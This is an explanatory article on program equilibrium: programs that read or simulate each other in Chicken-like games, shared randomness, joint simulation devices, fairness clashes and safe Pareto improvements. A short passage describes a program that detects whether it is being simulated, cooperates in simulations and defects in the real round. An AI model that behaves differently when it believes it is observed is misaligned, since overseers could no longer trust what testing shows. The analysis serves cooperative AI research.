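In Game 2, copying the other program gives each player only 4. The programs would do better if they took different actions, so a designer might reverse the rule and have each program run the other, then go straight if it yields and yield if it goes straight. The two players' actions then alternate at every step within one chain of simulations.

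But each program runs its own chain with its own random numbers, so the two outcomes are independent. If ε is small, each program goes straight about half the time, so they crash about a quarter of the time. They average about 3.5 points each, less than if both always yielded. Oesterheld told Filan that without shared randomness, the back-and-forth inside each program is "complete fiction", because the players have not coordinated on anything.

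The original program also can't take earlier defections into account, because it responds only to the other program's latest action. And it works badly with more than two players. If a program had to run two others each time, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and with ε at 0.1 the calculation would finish only one time in nine.

### A round number that both programs share

Cooper and colleagues solve these problems by giving all the programs the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. The programs treat the real game as one round of a longer repeated game, and the sequence determines which round it is. In a two-player game, each program takes four steps.

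1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. This count is *T*, and the program acts as if it were in round *T* + 1.
2. If *T* is 0, it takes its action for an opening round.
3. Otherwise, it reconstructs each earlier round by running both programs, including itself, on a shortened sequence. For round *t*, it removes the first *T* + 1 − *t* numbers.
4. It takes the action that its strategy for the repeated game prescribes after that history.

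Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.08. The first number below 0.1 comes after two others, so *T* is 2. If the strategy is to alternate and player 1 has the first good turn, the calculation looks like this.

| Round | Sequence the programs receive | *T* | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.08, … | 0 | Go straight | Yield |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.35, 0.08, … | 1 | Yield | Go straight |
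| 3 (real) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.08, … | 2 | Go straight | Yield |

A simulated program can't detect that numbers are missing from the start of its sequence, so it acts as it would in the real round. A program designed to break the rule in the real round will therefore also break it in simulations, where the opponent can detect it.

In Game 1, for example, both programs could yield until one goes straight, after which the other goes straight in every later round. A program that goes straight from the beginning avoids punishment only if *T* is 0. If ε is 0.1, it earns 7 a tenth of the time and at most 2 otherwise, so it averages at most 2.5.

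### Flagging private random numbers

Each program also has a private random sequence, which could help it cheat. Suppose player 2's program sometimes goes straight on a bad turn, depending on a private number. Player 1's program can simulate player 2's program only with different private numbers, so the simulation may show no defection even when player 2's program is about to defect in the real game.

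Cooper and colleagues therefore have the programs run each other through a special command. If the simulated program reads a private random number, the command returns a flag instead of an action, and the opponent's strategy can punish the flag like any other defection. The command flags even a program that reads a private number and ignores it, because no general method can determine whether a program's action depends on its private numbers. The flag also ensures that both programs reconstruct the same history, whatever their private numbers are.

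In some games the harshest punishment is random, so a program that punishes a defector will also trigger the flag. The other programs then need to work out who deviated first. This problem doesn't arise in Chicken, where the harshest punishment is always to go straight.

Programs may also have harmless reasons to use private random numbers, such as choosing a password. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that players might not need to punish private randomising in games where it does no harm.

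### What the programs can achieve, and how long they take

Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared sequence, programs of this kind can sustain any combination of average payoffs that a binding lottery over outcomes could produce, as long as each player gets more than the minimax payoff. All the programs must use the same sufficiently small ε.

The proof translates the program game into a repeated game with a discount factor of 1 − ε. The chance that the real game is round *t* + 1 is ε(1 − ε)^*t*, which is proportional to the weight of that round in the repeated game. Each player's expected payoff in the real game is therefore ε times their total discounted payoff in the repeated game. The proof can then use known results for repeated games, in which the players follow a fixed sequence of outcomes with the right average, and if anyone deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax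 payoff.

The basic version is very slow, because each simulation reconstructs all its earlier rounds from scratch. With two players, a program runs 3^*T* − 1 simulations, which is 8 if *T* is 2 and 59,048 if *T* is 10. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below 1/2, the average running time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to stop.

But most of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse each result, two players need at most 2*T* different simulations, or 18 on average when ε is 0.1. The average running time is then finite and grows no faster than some power of 1/ε, if the strategy itself is quick to compute. Oesterheld also suggested to Filan that a compiler could speed up his original program by recognising that the two programs will keep calling each other and drawing the number of steps directly.

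### Game 2: from 4.17 points to 5

Without shared randomness, the actions of two given programs are statistically independent. Suppose player 1 goes straight with probability *a* and player 2 with probability *b*. In Game 2 their average payoffs are

player 1: 4 + 4*a* − 2*b* − 6*ab*

player 2: 4 + 4*b* − 2*a* − 6*ab*.

The difference is 6(*a* − *b*), so the players get equal payoffs only if they go straight equally often. If both do so with probability *q*, each averages 4 + 2*q* − 6*q*². This is highest at *q* = 1/6, where it is about 4.17.

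With a shared sequence, the programs can always make exactly one player yield, so a fair rule gives each player 5, half of the maximum total of 10.

Programs that simulate each other can get arbitrarily close to a payoff of 4.17 without shared randomness. Each could go straight on a fixed schedule, in slightly more than one round in six, so that the other can check every simulated action. A conditional punishment then deters changes to the schedule. If player 2's program goes straight a little more often than agreed, player 1's program detects this and goes straight more often by almost the same amount. Both players' payoffs then follow the curve 4 + 2*q* − 6*q*², which falls once *q* is above 1/6, so player 2 ends up with less. This follows from a condition that Cooper and colleagues prove for programs with separate random sequences.

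| Programs in Game 2, with small ε | Chance of a crash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sequences, alternating | 25% | 3.5 |
| Separate sequences, going straight about one round in six | 3% | 4.17 |
| Shared sequence, alternating | 0 | 5 |

### Turn-taking becomes a coin toss

When the programs share a sequence and alternate, player 1 goes straight if *T* is even and player 2 does if *T* is odd. The real game lasts only one round, so what would be turn-taking in a repeated game works as a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues don't apply their algorithm to chicken, but it is easy to derive how fair the coin is:

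P(*T* is even) = ε + ε(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε)⁴ + …

= ε / [1 − (1 − ε)²]

= 1/(2 − ε).

This is always more than one half, but only slightly more if ε is small.

| ε | Average *T* | Chance that player 1 goes straight | Player 1's average in Game 2 | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 66.7% | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 52.6% | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50.3% | 5.02 | 4.98 |

Player 1's edge is equivalent to the advantage of going first in real turn-taking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player who gets the good turn first earns 51.6 points in total, and the other earns 48.4. Multiplying these totals by an ε of 0.1 gives 5.16 and 4.84. A smaller ε makes the coin fairer but requires more simulations.

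The players can also reduce or remove the bias without changing ε. They can replace simple alternation with the Thue–Morse order, in which player 1 goes straight if *T* written in binary has an even number of ones. With ε at 0.1, player 1 then wins 50.01% of the time. The players could make the coin exactly fair by using the first number in the shared sequence. This number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and ε if *T* is 0, and anywhere between ε and 1 otherwise. Player 1 can go straight when it falls in the lower half of its range.

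A shared coin alone would be enough in Game 2, but simulation deters defection more strongly. A program that always goes straight averages about 4 against one that only follows the coin. If the other program follows the coin but goes straight whenever it finds an earlier defection, that average falls to at most 0.8 when ε is 0.1. In Game 1, the players need this deterrent to sustain mutual yielding.

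### What the designers still have to agree on

The programs no longer need matching source code, but their designers must choose the same random sequence, the same ε and the same order of turns. Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan that this is a drawback of the newer method, since his original program doesn't need a common sequence.

Programs with different values of ε still stop, but they can disagree about whose turn it is. Suppose player 1 uses 0.1 and player 2 uses 0.05. Half the time, the first number below 0.1 is also below 0.05, and they calculate the same *T*. Otherwise player 2's *T* is larger, and slightly more likely than not to indicate a different turn from player 1's. If both programs only followed the order, they would take the same action about a quarter of the time and average about 4.2 points each. If they also punished apparent defections, they could do much worse, because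 each program's simulations would show the other taking turns at the wrong time.

Programs that use different public sources do as badly as programs with no shared source. Each program simulates a perfectly coordinated history based on its own sequence, but their real actions are independent. In Game 2, alternating programs would then fall back to about 3.5 points each.

### Why punishment can fail without a shared source

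With three or more players, separate random numbers can also keep the others from jointly punishing a defector. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. But if any two hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.

With a shared random sequence, the other two pirates' programs detect the same defection by pirate 1 and both hire the lawyer. Without a shared sequence, each runs pirate 1's program on different random numbers. Suppose pirate 1's program defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the others then detects a defection at most three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both hire the lawyer in only nine cases out of sixteen, and pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If they punish by defecting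 instead, pirate 1 still averages 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that respond only to simulations can keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium, under a mild condition that stops programs from punishing others by running forever. Tennenholtz's programs can, because they compare program texts, and every program that compares the same texts gets the same answer. In chicken, each player has only one opponent, so punishment needs no coordination.

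### Running the simulation for both players

The players could watch the same simulation instead of simulating each other separately. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study a device that shows two agents a simulation of their own game before they act. The simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on. At each level, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation and the agents at that level must act immediately.

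The number of nested simulations then equals *T*. Both agents see this number, so they can use it to decide who yields, with odds of 50.3 to 49.7 when the chance of refusal is 1%. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the device gives the players the same strategic choices and average payoffs as an infinitely repeated game. Cooper and colleagues describe their own programs as roughly a decentralised version of the device.

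The prisoner's dilemma requires the nesting. If the device ran only one simulation, agents who had watched it would know they were real and would defect. In Game 2, a single simulation would be enough. The simulated agents could each choose at random between yielding and going straight, and the real agents could treat these choices as the two picks in a jointly controlled lottery. The real agents would obey the lottery's result even though they knew they were real.

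The device can enforce unfair outcomes as well as good ones. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent demands that it defect and the other cooperate whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. They expect such problems to be limited in practice, because the players have to agree to use a device and would refuse one they expected to lose by. If the players of Game 2 would otherwise randomise separately and earn 2.67 each, neither should accept a coin that gives them less than an 11% chance of winning.

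*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends Oesterheld's method to players with private information. In one of its examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the other side could attack. The country's program can withhold this information unless the other side's program has committed to the agreed outcome.

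As Cooper and colleagues explain, these programs share a randomising device that has access to how many simulations deep a program is. It gives every program at the same depth the same signal about whether to stop, so they all stop together without having to shorten a sequence themselves. The programs also show each other the exact probabilities of their actions. If a program went straight 10% of the time when it should always yield, the other would detect this immediately, whereas a single sampled action would reveal it only one time in ten. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that players without a trusted provider of random signals could all use the same natural source of randomness.

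### The problem of a last round

The players could also create the shared sequence by combining random seeds from their source code. But a seed of limited length can produce only a limited number of sequences, so *T* has a maximum. A program in the last possible round could infer that it was not in a simulation, because no program in a later round could be simulating it.

This is harmless in Game 2, where the loser of the toss still does best to yield. In Game 1, a program in the last round could earn 7 instead of 6 by going straight against an opponent that was going to yield. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make this impractical, because finding the last round would mean calculating every possible sequence. The potential gain also shrinks as the seeds get longer. With ε at 0.1, the chance that *T* reaches 100 is about 1 in 38,000.

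A tight limit on simulations makes the real game much more likely to be the last round. Suppose the joint device runs another simulation 80% of the time but never goes more than three deep. Kovarik and colleagues calculate that the real game is then the fourth and last round 51.2% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would unravel, since agents who would defect in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the one before.

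They note that some other games allow cooperation even with a fixed number of rounds, and Game 1 is one of them. The players could yield together in the first three rounds and toss a public coin in the fourth, where anyone who had defected earlier would automatically lose the toss. A player who went straight in the third round would gain 1 point if that round was real but lose an average of 2.5 points if the fourth was, and the fourth is four times as likely to be real. The players would average 5.23 points each, compared with 4.67 from randomising separately.

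### Telling a simulation from reality

All these methods fail if a program can find out whether it is in a simulation. In Game 1, such a program could yield in every simulated round and go straight in the real one.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that some simulations can be perfect. Suppose Alice and Bob each let a third person, Cecile, donate up to $100,000 to a charity on their behalf. Each submits a program that receives a list of the amounts chosen in earlier simulations and returns a new amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, the programs cannot distinguish the run that determines the real donation from the simulated ones. But if the programs had to pay through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of the banks' systems to simulate the programs.

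Another obstacle is that simulating the other player can reduce the simulator's own payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a case where player 1 can either trust player 2 or accept a lower payoff to simulate them first, while player 2 can defect always or only some of the time. If player 1 always simulated, player 2 would defect less, and player 1 would then do better to trust player 2 without simulating. If player 1 never simulated, player 2 would always defect, and simulating would be worth the lower payoff. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise. The players of Game 2 can avoid this loss if they have a public coin, because neither then needs to inspect the other.

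## When the two sides bring different fair rules

Two designers can both want a coin toss and still submit programs that collide. Suppose player 2's designer in Game 2 writes the joint-coin program with even odds, which gives each player an average of 5 points. Player 1's designer writes the same program with odds of 70 to 30 in player 1's favour, which gives player 1 an average of 6.2 and player 2 an average of 3.8. Each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and falls back on going straight. Both players get 0, although either coin would have given both more.

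The designer who wants 70 to 30 may sincerely think it fair. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) describes two parties who could settle a territorial dispute by lottery instead of war. One accepts only a lottery weighted by each side's chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only even odds.

Programs can clash even if both rules give equal shares. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, and player 1's program follows a public coin in every round while player 2's takes turns. The coin and the schedule select the same winner only half the time. In the other rounds the players either crash or both yield, so each averages 3.5 points instead of 5. If each program also goes straight forever after the first departure from its own rule, the crashes become permanent after two rounds on average. Yet with a discount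 factor of 0.9, the choice between the two rules changes either player's total payoff by only 1.6 points.

Exact comparison of source code makes these clashes likely because it has only two results, "same" and "different". A program with a 70 in place of a 50 gets the same response as one that always goes straight. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one designer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who puts the two clauses in the opposite order. The programs follow the same rule but defect against each other. Designers who write their programs at different times may have no chance to agree on the exact text.

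Most of the damage comes from the fallback rather than the disagreement about odds. Suppose each program instead follows its own coin, and both use the same random number between 0 and 1. Player 1's program goes straight if the number is below 0.7, and player 2's goes straight if it is 0.5 or more. They crash only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.7, which happens 20% of the time. Player 1 then averages 4.6, which is less than it would get by accepting even odds, and player 2 averages 3.4.

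### Recognising a program by what it does

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether different cooperative programs for the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with each other. The program that compares texts fails to cooperate with any of the others. The note then considers four programs that respond to their opponent's behaviour.

| Program | When it cooperates |
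|---|---|
| Simulating program | With a small probability ε, without looking at the opponent; otherwise it runs the opponent and copies its action |
| Proof-based program | If it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it |
| Conditional program | If it can prove that the opponent cooperates whenever it does so itself |
| Prudent program | If it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and is likely enough to defect against a program that always defects |

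Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed the proof-based programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to cooperate even with opponents whose source code differs from their own, but never with an opponent that defects. The conditional program comes from Critch and colleagues.

Oesterheld proved that any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 and the prudent program's certainty threshold isn't too high. For example, if ε is 0.1, the simulating program defects against a constant defector only 90% of the time, so a prudent program that required 95% would defect against the simulating program.

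A short proof shows that the conditional program and the simulating program cooperate with each other. If the conditional program cooperates, the simulating program does too, either by chance or by copying. The conditional program can prove this, so it cooperates, and the simulating program copies it.

The proof-based program's task seems circular, because it has to predict an opponent that is predicting it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. It states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the simulating program cooperates. If P is provable, the proof-based program cooperates, so the simulating program does too, and P is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

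In Game 2, judging programs by their behaviour cannot settle a disagreement about odds. A program with 70 to 30 odds behaves differently from one with even odds, so an accurate test will detect the difference, but the other program must still decide how to respond. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory has no clear answer to how harshly to punish an opponent that defects 5% more often than it should. If an opponent cooperates in a way that favours its own side, one option they discussed is to keep cooperating but punish it just enough to make the bias unprofitable.

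### Accepting an unfair coin some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposes a way to decide how much punishment is enough. In his example, two agents would get 8 each without a deal and 12 each from a deal that one of them thinks fair. That agent should refuse a split of 11 for itself and 13 for the other, because accepting would reward the other for claiming a larger share. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the other then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the fair deal and gains nothing by claiming more.

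In a later work of fiction, Yudkowsky achieved the same effect by having the agent choose at random whether to accept an unfair offer. The agent accepts with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing on average by making the offer. Suppose player 2 in Game 2 thinks even odds are fair, and so wants to hold player 1 to an average of 5. The 70 to 30 coin is worth 6.2 to player 1, so player 2 should accept it with probability at most 5/6.2, or 80.6%. If player 2 goes straight the rest of the time and player 1 does too, they crash in 19.4% of games, and player 2 averages 3.06.

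Player 2 can do better by refusing only some of the tosses it loses, because refusing the whole coin also throws away tosses it would have won. If player 2 ignores the result in 15% of games, always after losing the toss, player 1 again averages 5 points and player 2 averages 3.5. The table shows how many points player 2 gives up under each way of holding player 1 to 5.

| Odds that player 1 demands | Value to player 1 if player 2 always accepts | Player 2 refuses the whole coin | Player 2 refuses only tosses it has lost |
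|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 5.6 | 11% crashes, average 3.93 | 7.5% crashes, average 4.25 |
| 70 to 30 | 6.2 | 19% crashes, average 3.06 | 15% crashes, average 3.5 |
| 90 to 10 | 7.4 | 32% crashes, average 1.76 | 30% crashes, average 2 |
| 100 to 0 | 8 | 37.5% crashes, average 1.25 | 37.5% crashes, average 1.25 |

These figures assume that player 1's program keeps following its own coin. If it instead always went straight because it found that player 2's program sometimes refuses, player 2 would have to yield or they would crash every time.

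In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in which each side gets the amount the other considers fair for it. Player 1 would get 5 and player 2 would get 3.8. In Game 2, programs that can read each other could reach these averages without any crashes if both yield 60% of the time, player 1 wins 30% of the time and player 2 wins 10% of the time. Their combined score is 1.2 points lower than with a coin that always picks a winner, because of the times when both yield.

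### Strategic claims about fairness

Each side may choose its standard of fairness to gain an advantage. Under Armstrong's version, a player's payoff depends only on what the other side considers fair. As commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, a player can therefore threaten to adopt a harsher standard without lowering its own payoff. Yudkowsky's version makes the demander slightly worse off for each step away from the fair split. A steeper penalty discourages false claims more, but it also causes larger losses when the two sides honestly disagree.

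The penalty also has to allow for opponents who accept anything. Suppose most players accept the 70 to 30 coin 80% of the time, which gives the demander 4.96 on average. If just over 3% of players always accept it, the demander averages more than the 5 an even coin would give. To deter the demand when 10% always accept, the others would have to lower their acceptance rate to about 78%.

If both sides follow the probabilistic rule but have different ideas of fairness, both can lose a lot. Suppose a public coin flip decides whose proposal they consider. Player 1 proposes a coin that gives player 1 70% of the wins, and player 2 accepts it 80.6% of the time. Player 2 proposes an even coin, but player 1 thinks player 2 deserves only 3.8 and accepts it only 76% of the time. On average, player 1 gets 4.4 and player 2 gets 3.43, and both would have done better by always using either coin. If each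 player claims 70% of the wins, they crash in 39% of games and average 3.06 each.

A player who can publish a standard first also has an advantage. Suppose player 2 reads player 1's program before choosing a reply, and finds that it treats 70 to 30 as fair and accepts an even coin slightly less than 76% of the time. Player 2 expects just under 3.8 from proposing the even coin and exactly 3.8 from accepting player 1's coin, so player 2 gives in, just as if player 1 had committed to going straight.

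If neither side can see the other's choice in time, they may commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Because each can check what the other has done only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. A clause withdrawing the demand after a clash would not necessarily help, because an opponent who knew about it could exploit it by demanding more.

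### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to make the clash less harmful without changing the demands. Their programs use a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how both sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. In the simplest version, each program contains a default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes.

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default program.
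2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If another outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other, each program's rule names an improvement.
4. If both name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to the default outcome.

In Game 2, the defaults might be the even coin and the 70 to 30 coin, which together lead to a crash. If both programs name mutual yielding as the improvement, each player gets 4 instead of 0. But player 2 would then prefer a clash to accepting player 1's coin, which gives player 2 only 3.8. Player 1 therefore has a reason not to offer mutual yielding. If the programs name different improvements, they crash as before.

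To deal with this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there beats for both sides. After a crash in Game 2, player 1 can safely add every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 2 points and player 1 at least 2. Player 2 can get 2 points by always conceding, so this offer gives player 2 no reason to prefer a clash. Player 2 can add the corresponding outcomes, and the two additions overlap where each player gets 2 points.

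Their theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can gain without the other losing. In Game 2 the efficient outcomes range from 8 and 2 to 2 and 8, so each player is guaranteed 2 points. This is less than the 2.67 from randomising separately, but it prevents the worst result of incompatible demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher guarantee is possible in general. A player who thinks the other may accept a very one-sided deal can lose that deal by adding a more generous one, since the selection rule might pick the generous one.

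The theorem holds even if the players mispredict each other or disagree about what is fair. It assumes that they know each other's payoffs, commit independently and can read each other's programs exactly. It also assumes that when two programs look equally good to a player, the player prefers the one that accepts more outcomes. The most debatable assumption is that players are certain that offering these extra outcomes won't make anyone bargain harder against them.

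DiGiovanni has since acknowledged a problem with this assumption, which makes the guarantee less secure than the theorem alone suggests. The published algorithm offers the 2-point outcome even to an opponent that bargains harder during renegotiation, so the opponent risks little by bargaining harder. Offering that outcome only if the opponent doesn't bargain harder appears to solve this, but DiGiovanni had not confirmed it formally as of April 2026.

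Making a clash less harmful may also lead players to demand more. Suppose a player in Game 2 can take an even coin or insist on winning every time. If a clash is worth 0 to the player, insisting is better only when the opponent gives in more than 62.5% of the time. If a clash is worth 2, that threshold falls to 50%. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring players to make the same demands they would have made if the opponent had not agreed to renegotiate. A stricter version requires the same demands they would have made if they had known in advance that the opponent would refuse.

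### What could make one rule the obvious choice

These methods limit how much the players lose when their rules differ, but the players do best if they bring the same rule. Even odds have an advantage in Game 2 because the game is symmetric. A designer who prefers 70–30 odds must also choose which player gets the 70, and the payoffs give no reason to favour either one. There is also only one even coin, but there are infinitely many unequal ones.

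Symmetry alone doesn't determine which rule to use, since a coin and turn-taking both give equal or nearly equal shares. A coin is the more natural choice for a single round because there may be no later turn to compensate the loser. For repeated play, turn-taking is simple and familiar, and using a coin to decide who goes first makes it fair. Two designers who follow these customs could choose the same rule without talking.

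They would still need to write it in compatible ways. A published standard could fix the odds, the source of random numbers and the meaning of each result, much as the letters X and Y gave the students in Hong Kong an obvious way to read a random message. It could also specify what a program should do when the other side uses a different rule. A platform that offers only one coin goes further than a standard, but it lets whoever runs the platform choose the odds.

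### Equal shares when a crash costs one side more

Symmetry is a weaker guide when the stakes differ. Suppose a crash in Game 2 gives player 2 −10 instead of 0, and all the other payoffs stay the same. An even coin still gives each player 5 on average, since it never causes a crash. But player 1 might argue for better odds because a crash would now be worse for player 2. One way to set the odds is to give both players equal gains over what they would get without a deal, but the result depends on what "without a deal" means.

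| What happens without a deal | Payoffs without a deal | Player 1's chance of winning under equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets their minimax payoff | 2 and 2 | 50% |
| They randomise separately at the equilibrium rate | 2.67 and 3.5 | 43% |
| They crash | 0 and −10 | 100%, and player 2 still gains more |

The second row favours the more vulnerable player. In that equilibrium, player 1 goes straight only a quarter of the time, because that is enough to make player 2 indifferent between the two actions. Player 2 still goes straight two-thirds of the time. In the last row, player 1 gains 8 points compared with a crash and player 2 gains 12, even if player 1 wins every toss.

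Unequal stakes also affect how well a player can resist an unfair demand. If player 2 gets −10 from a crash and refuses the 70 to 30 coin 19.4% of the time, player 2's average falls from 3.8 to 1.1. If player 1 gets the −10 instead, player 2 needs to refuse only 7.4% of the time and averages 3.5. The probabilistic rule therefore lowers a player's average much more when that player has more to lose from a crash.

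Equalising the players' payoffs doesn't solve the problem, because payoffs in game theory have no common scale. Yudkowsky concedes this and assumes that the agents have some way of identifying a fair split. Doubling all of player 2's payoffs in Game 2 wouldn't change how either player should act, but under a rule that equalised average payoffs, it would raise player 1's chance of winning from 50% to 78%. Each player would have a reason to understate their own payoffs, since the player with the smaller stated payoffs wins more often. An even coin gives neither player a reason to misreport their payoffs, because its odds don't depend on them.
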